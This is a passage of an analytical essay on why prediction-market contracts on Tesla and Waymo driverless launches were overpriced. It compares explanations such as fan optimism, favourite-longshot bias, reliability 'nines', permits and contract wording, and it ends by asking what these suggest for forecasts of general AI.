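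The writer of the original warning came closer, although he retracted his post. He had imagined a world in which AI became dangerous while cars still couldn't drive themselves, because he thought driving and handling objects required different abilities from writing software. One of the people who proposed the bet had replied that he would be "genuinely baffled" if AGI could be imminent without good self-driving cars, dishwashing robots or AI that did well on mathematical word problems. Four years later, AI systems had reached gold level at the Olympiad, while Tesla's cars drove themselves without supervision in only two states.

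## Why driverless deadlines were missed

The companies delivered driverless cars later than they had promised, and some traders paid too much for contracts on the promised dates. The reason for the delay may not explain the overpricing. If everyone knows that driving software takes years to make safe, the price of "Yes" should be low, and traders can be accurate even when the company is late. Each of the five explanations below accounts for the delay, the overpricing or both, and each predicts that different contracts will be mispriced.

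### Company dates and loyal buyers

Question writers often take their deadlines from the company. Musk promised robotaxis in Austin for June 2025 and unsupervised FSD for the end of that year, and Polymarket listed contracts with those deadlines. Since companies tend to announce the dates they hope for, most questions written this way should resolve "No". For "Yes" to be overpriced, some buyers, such as the company's fans, must also trust its promises too much.

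If fans cause the overpricing, "Yes" should be most overpriced for companies with devoted followers, and even more so after the promoter draws attention to a contract. It should be priced about right where nobody has a favorite.

The best evidence for this comes from *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026), which compared Kalshi contracts about a single company or person with contracts about broad quantities such as inflation or the price of bitcoin. The paper averaged the price of "Yes" over the first 80% of each market's trading life, before prices converge on the outcome. In the typical market on a company or person, that price was 4.5 percentage points higher than the share of such markets that ended in "Yes", compared with 0.2 points in the broad markets. The gap in company and personal markets was widest in the middle of the price range, where contracts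 priced in the forties paid out only 37% of the time. From late 2024 onward, buyers more often lost money by being on the wrong side of these markets, even as Kalshi grew.

Traders overpay for "Yes" on contracts about companies, but not by enough to explain the largest errors. The 59% price on unsupervised FSD in June 2025 was perhaps 20 points too high, while the widest gap in the Kalshi data is 8.6 points. Many of the Kalshi contracts are about things like which words an executive will say on an earnings call, and these may attract different buyers than contracts on product launches do.

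Loyal buyers are a good explanation for the jump to 45% after Musk's post about the June robotaxi contract. They poorly explain why the price of the California contract fell the next month, when Musk promised robotaxis there. They don't explain Waymo's Dallas contract at all, which had the worst confirmed error of the expansion markets, because Waymo has nothing like Musk's following.

A company's announced date may mislead people who aren't fans by making a launch look scheduled when it isn't. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, checked Polymarket prices one day before 51 interest-rate decisions by central banks, which announce their meeting dates in advance. All 51 prices were on the correct side of 50%. For geopolitical events without a schedule, such as military strikes and ceasefires, the figure was 109 out of 193. Tesla can meet Musk's launch dates only if its software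 is ready, whereas a central bank can hold its meeting on the planned date whatever the economy does.

### Is "Yes" too expensive everywhere?

Traders may overpay for "Yes" on any subject, not just driverless cars. People who believe this often point out that most contracts end in "No". Fan and colleagues found that this was true of 74% of the Yes/No markets Polymarket had settled by September 2026.

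That share alone doesn't show whether prices are wrong. If "Yes" costs 26 cents on average and pays out 26% of the time, neither side has an advantage. Protos' *This bot only bets ‘No’ on Polymarket* describes Nothing Ever Happens, a trading program the artist Sterling Crispin built to buy only "No". The program has lost money, possibly because of its choice of markets, but its losses show that the high share of "No" outcomes isn't an easy source of profit.

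Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, compared prices with outcomes for 46,282 Kalshi contracts. People who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit. Small pricing errors can cause large losses on cheap contracts. A contract that costs 5 cents and pays out 3% of the time is only 2 cents too expensive, but its buyers lose an average of 40% of what they spend.

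Bürgi and colleagues could reproduce this pattern by assuming that traders' average belief lies slightly too close to 50%. If the true probability is p, the average belief is

p + 0.09 × (0.5 − p).

A rough estimate of this tilt's effect treats the price as the average belief. On that assumption, the six Waymo cities that averaged 6% in May 2026 had a true chance of under 2%, and the 17% price for Tesla in California corresponds to about 14%. The 59% price corresponds to 60%, so it was very slightly too low. The tilt therefore explains why hopeless contracts cost a few cents, but not why some contracts that failed were expensive. The study also covers only the last ten days before each market closed, when driverless contracts were usually cheap.

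Tied-up money could have a similar effect over longer periods, because a bet against an unlikely event ties up most of a dollar until the deadline. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) explains that for likely events "Yes" ties up more money, so prices drift closer to 50% when the deadline is further away.

Traders in driverless contracts lose little interest by tying up their money. If money could earn 4% a year elsewhere, a trader who bet against unsupervised FSD when "Yes" was priced at 59 cents would have given up 0.8 cents of interest on her 41 cents over six months. A buyer of "Yes" would have given up 1.2 cents. Since "Yes" buyers lost more interest, this should, if anything, have pushed the price down.

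Tied-up money may not cause the bias even in cheap contracts. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* argues that prices improve when traders can reuse their collateral. But in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) found that buyers of cheap Polymarket contracts lost no less in events where traders could share collateral between outcomes.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also found that the size and even the direction of the bias depend on how the contracts are weighted. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar spent, though the margin of error includes zero. When every contract had equal weight, they lost 6.3 cents per dollar. When related contracts were grouped and each group had equal weight, they gained 4.1 cents. A series of deadlines is one such group, which is another reason not to count every failed Tesla deadline separately.

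The bias also varies by subject. Le found that prices in political markets were too close to 50%, while those in short-term weather markets were too far from it. A correction estimated from election markets could therefore make a forecast about driverless cars worse.

### Right about the event, wrong about the date

Fan and colleagues studied 338 deadline series on geopolitical conflicts. They treated the prices in each series as one forecast and separated whether the event would happen by the last deadline from when it would happen if it did. Only about an eighth of the information in the prices concerned timing.

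One of their examples resembles Tesla's. On January 14, 2026, traders put the chance of a US strike on Iran by January 31 at 78%. The deadline passed without a strike. By February 27, the contract for a strike by the end of February had fallen to 7%, and the strike came the next day. Similarly, the contract for unsupervised FSD by the end of 2025 had peaked at 75% and was close to zero by late December, and Tesla removed its first monitors three weeks after the deadline. Evidently, people can expect an event too soon and then give up just before it happens even when they aren't excited about AI.

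It is harder to say whether traders usually expect events too soon. Fan and colleagues took the first deadline priced at 50% or more as the date that traders expected. One day before the event, this date was typically 18 days too late. But that comparison could hardly have shown traders expecting the event too soon, because contracts with earlier deadlines had already expired. When earlier prices are included, at least one contract that went on to fail had closed at 50% or higher on some day in 21 of 57 events.

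The same method works on the Tesla prices from January 12, 2026, which were 29% for a launch by the end of March and 44% for one by the end of June. Dividing the first by the second shows that traders gave a 66% chance that a launch by the end of June would come by the end of March. If the chance of a launch had been the same every day, the March price would have been about 23%. The actual price was six points higher, so traders leaned toward an early launch, which was reasonable given that Tesla was already testing empty cars.

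Even traders who notice a bias may not be able to remove it. Bartlett and O'Hara calculated that someone who sold "Yes" to every willing buyer in the company and personal markets would have made $9.91 million before fees, compared with $4.58 million for someone who traded on both sides. But the "Yes" seller's results would have varied more than three times as much from market to market, and her worst markets all ended in "Yes", often because some buyers knew something she didn't. Someone who sells "Yes" on Tesla has the same problem, since the company's employees may know before she does when the monitors will be removed from the cars.

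### How rare serious errors have to be

Around 2014 Andrej Karpathy rode through Palo Alto in a Waymo that drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. He led the development of Tesla's driving software from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described the years since that ride as a "march of nines". Software that works 90% of the time has its first nine, and each further nine, to 99% and then 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. He guessed that Tesla had gained two or three nines during his five years there.

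Early nines are easy for a passenger to notice, and later ones are almost impossible. Suppose every trip is ten miles long:

| Trips without a serious error | Miles per serious error | Chance that ten trips show no error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 100 | 35% |
| 99% | 1,000 | 90% |
| 99.9% | 10,000 | 99% |
| 99.99% | 100,000 | 99.9% |
| 99.999% | 1 million | 99.99% |

Someone who takes ten trips will probably have the same experience in a car that handles 99% of trips without failure as in one that handles 99.999%. At Karpathy's pace of 20 to 30 months per nine, adding the three nines that separate them would take five to seven and a half years.

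Companies collect more miles than any passenger, but even a long clean record proves less than it seems to. If serious errors occur at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%, which gives

r = 3/n.

After 100,000 miles without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as one every 33,000 miles. If there had been one error in those miles, the rate could be as high as about one every 21,000.

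The creator of Manifold's Level 4 market, dreev, gave his own rough estimate that human drivers have one non-fatal crash every 500,000 miles and one death every 100 million. By those figures, a car that has driven 100,000 miles without a crash could still have a crash rate 15 times that of a person. It would need to drive 1.5 million miles without a crash to show that it crashes no more often than a person, and 300 million miles without a death to show the same for deaths.

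Tesla began in Austin with about a dozen cars. If each had driven 100 miles a day, they would have needed 83 days to reach 100,000 miles and more than three years to reach 1.5 million. Tesla added cars, and its update for the last quarter of 2025 showed about 650,000 robotaxi miles, according to traders on the same Manifold page. But the cars had some crashes over that distance, and monitors may have prevented others. By the end of 2025, Tesla couldn't have proved from its robotaxis alone that they were as safe as human drivers. It also had other evidence, including its customers' supervised driving, so the arithmetic doesn't establish how long it had to wait. By October 2026 it had reported no injuries in 3.1 million driverless miles, which limits the injury rate to about one per million miles but provides very little evidence about the death rate.

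If reliability is the main obstacle, good demonstrations should come years before a public service, regardless of the company or regulator. That is roughly what happened. Waymo took about twelve years to go from Karpathy's ride to a service open to everyone in at least eight cities. Tesla kept its monitors for seven months in a state that didn't require them. Cruise lost its permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

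One weakness of this explanation is that it fits almost any delay, because nobody knows in advance how many nines of reliability are left to gain. Progress also isn't steady. If the incident figures a Manifold trader cited are even roughly right, Tesla gained a full nine in the four months to February 2026.

The difficulty of making driverless cars reliable explains the overpricing only if traders judged the cars by their demonstrations. They did in December 2025, when the sighting of one empty Tesla in Austin raised the market price of unsupervised FSD from 7% to 54%, although it gave almost no evidence that the cars failed rarely enough to drive unsupervised.

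Paul Christiano, who lost his own bets on driverless cars, agrees that the gap between "pretty good" and good enough is much larger than outsiders expect. But he argued in 2023 that people generalize too much from this one case. Even among human jobs, driving has a reputation for depending on vigilance. Most minutes are easy, but the driver must avoid mistakes in the rare hard ones. A software engineer, by contrast, can write tests, think for an hour and fix an error before it does harm. Driving may also be harder than it looks, since humans find it easy because they evolved to perceive and react quickly.

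Karpathy disagrees about software. He thinks code that people rely on has the same problem as driving, because one mistake can leak the personal data of hundreds of millions of people. Both views can be right about different code, since a programmer can discard a faulty prototype without harm but can't undo a leak.

### Permits, cars and cities

A company with finished software still needs permission to use it, as well as vehicles, depots and staff. If these requirements cause the delays, the longest delays should occur where the rules are strictest, and some companies should have working cars waiting for approval.

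California in 2025 fits the first half of this prediction, since Tesla lacked the permits to offer its Austin service there. But Tesla hadn't applied for them, so it wasn't waiting on the DMV. Dreev had written into his market's rules that approval would count as evidence for Tesla's autonomy, and that it would count against Tesla if Musk was bluffing about approval.

Tesla needed no comparable permits in Texas, but it still put an employee in every car in Austin in June 2025. This suggests that regulators did not cause most of the delay.

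Regulation and reliability are also hard to separate. Cruise's suspension in California, for example, was a regulatory delay caused by a failure of the car.

A shortage of vehicles doesn't explain much of the delay. In 2018 Waymo made agreements with Jaguar for up to 20,000 cars and with Chrysler for up to 62,000 minivans, but in August 2025 its commercial fleet had about 2,000 vehicles. Karpathy says the fleet stayed small because the cars weren't yet economical, since Waymo has to pay for the vehicles, their maintenance and the staff who assist them remotely. A company that loses money on each car has a reason to expand slowly even if the software is ready.

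Roll-out better explains the missed deadline in Dallas, where driverless rides began on schedule and the waiting list was the only remaining obstacle. Waymo presumably kept the list to match the number of riders to the number of cars.

### A service or a score

Most driverless-car contracts require a named company to open a service to the public in a named place, whereas benchmark forecasts usually concern the best score by any AI system. This difference could make forecasters too optimistic about driverless cars and too pessimistic about benchmarks, even if they understood both technologies equally well.

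A robotaxi launch requires several things to go right, such as removing the monitors and admitting the public. If there are five such steps, each with an independent 80% chance of success, all five will go right only 33% of the time. A forecaster who thinks about one typical step will therefore expect too much from the launch. Benchmark forecasts can err in the other direction, because only one company has to succeed. If five AI companies each have an independent 30% chance of reaching a certain score by the deadline, at least one will reach it 83% of the time, so a forecaster who thinks about one typical company will expect too little. Real steps and companies aren't independent, which makes both effects smaller.

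If this is right, forecasts of driverless tests should be less optimistic than forecasts of driverless services, and AI forecasts should become too optimistic when the predicted event requires a product. Both predictions have some support. WeRide began driverless tests in California about four years before Metaculus users expected it to. AI systems reached gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but a Polymarket contract on this, whose rules relied on competitions with extra conditions, apparently resolved to "No".

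AI companies' revenue is strong evidence that putting a product into use isn't always slow. Revenue requires a product that people will pay for, yet it was the largest underestimate in the AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025. Carbon dioxide removal machines and hydrogen plants did fall short of forecasts, which suggests that the delay comes from building physical things or from having to make them safe first.

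Traders also misread contract rules in markets that don't involve technology. In January 2026 Kalshi had a contract on whether Netflix executives would say "Warner Bros" on an earnings call, and one of them said "Warner Brothers". Bartlett and O'Hara report that the price of "Yes" reached about 90 cents, then fell below 40 cents over the next 40 minutes as other traders bet that only the exact phrase would count. Buyers in the Dallas market made a similar mistake when they overlooked the rule against invitation-only service, although they had months to read it.

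### Comparing the explanations

The table shows how well each explanation accounts for the overpriced forecasts, not for the lateness of the cars. "Slightly" means an explanation accounts for a few points at most.

| Forecast | Company dates and fans | General tilt | Reliability | Permits and roll-out | Contract requirements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Austin robotaxis by June 2025, after Musk's post | Well | Slightly | Partly | No | Well |
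| Unsupervised FSD by the end of 2025 | Partly | Slightly | Well | No | Well |
| Tesla in California by the end of 2025 | Partly | Slightly | Partly | Well | No |
| Waymo in Dallas by June 2026 | No | No | No | Partly | Well |
| Self-driving ride service by the end of 2018 (Metaculus) | Partly | No | Well | No | Partly |
| Ten US cities by July 2023 (Christiano) | No | No | Well | Partly | No |

The difficulty of making the cars reliable best explains why forecasts made years ahead were wrong. Christiano wasn't a fan of any company, and rewording his bets would have made little difference. A contract's requirements mattered more when its deadline was only a few months away. By then everyone could see roughly how good the cars were, and the payout depended on who could ride and who else was in the car.

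The markets' general bias explains the least, although it has the most data behind it. It mainly affects low-priced contracts, which were rarely the ones that were badly wrong.

Six forecasts are too few to rank the explanations with much confidence, and I chose no case in which traders were too pessimistic.

The explanations also overlap. Tesla presumably kept its monitors because it didn't yet trust the software, and the contract's rules required a "No" resolution because the monitors were present.

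### Would forecasts of general AI have the same problems?

That depends on what counts as general AI. Metaculus' question on "weakly general" AI is based on test results. Christiano prefers to define it as AI systems that affect the economy as much as cheap simulations of any human expert would. In July 2023 he gave this about a 30% chance of happening by July 2033. He thinks he should have given driverless cars a similar chance in 2016, also looking about seven to ten years ahead.

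If a forecast defines success as a test result, permits and vehicles don't matter, and reliability matters much less. A system that gets one question in ten wrong can still pass a test with a 90% threshold. Several companies are trying, and only one has to succeed. These factors suggest that the dates in such forecasts are more likely to be too late than too early.

A test of general ability usually requires one system to do several things. A system with an 80% chance of passing each of four independent tests has only a 41% chance of passing all four, so a forecaster who considers the tests one at a time will be too optimistic. The wording can also cause problems, as it did with the Olympiad contract.

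Tying up money in a bet hardly affected the driverless contracts, but it becomes a serious problem over ten years. At 4% interest, 80 cents grows to $1.18 in a decade, so someone certain that general AI won't arrive by then would do better to collect the interest than to bet 80 cents against it for a payout of one dollar. Betting against it is worthwhile only if "yes" costs more than about 32 cents. An exchange can reduce this problem by paying interest on traders' money, and Metaculus avoids it because its forecasters don't stake money.

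If general AI is defined by the work it does in the economy, the driverless record seems more relevant, because small errors add up over long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time. To raise that to 90%, it must get each step right 99.9% of the time. An employer who has to pay someone to watch the system throughout, as Tesla does with its monitors, saves little.

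Christiano's point about checking is the main reply. If a reliable test shows whether the work is right, a system with a 37% success rate can try again, which a car can't do with a left turn. Three independent attempts will produce at least one correct result about 75% of the time. AI companies can also sell to new customers without building a vehicle for each one, and their revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected.

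A driverless car's computer has to run on the car's battery, a limit that doesn't apply to office software or a language model in a data center. An earlier Tesla driving computer used a chip that drew about 36 watts. A computer that drew 100 times as much would use 36 kilowatt-hours on a ten-hour drive, around two thirds of the energy in a 55-kilowatt-hour battery. More efficient chips relax this limit.

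The people working on self-driving cars whom Christiano consulted thought his 30% for driverless cars in ten cities by 2023 was too high, while the general AI researchers he most respected thought his 30% for AI by 2033 was too low. This difference is a reason to take the AI forecast more seriously, though some of those researchers may have the same interest in optimistic dates as the car executives did.

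If Christiano is right about vigilance, AI should take over soonest in work where someone can catch mistakes before they cause harm, such as much of programming, and latest in work like surgery, where mistakes cause immediate harm.
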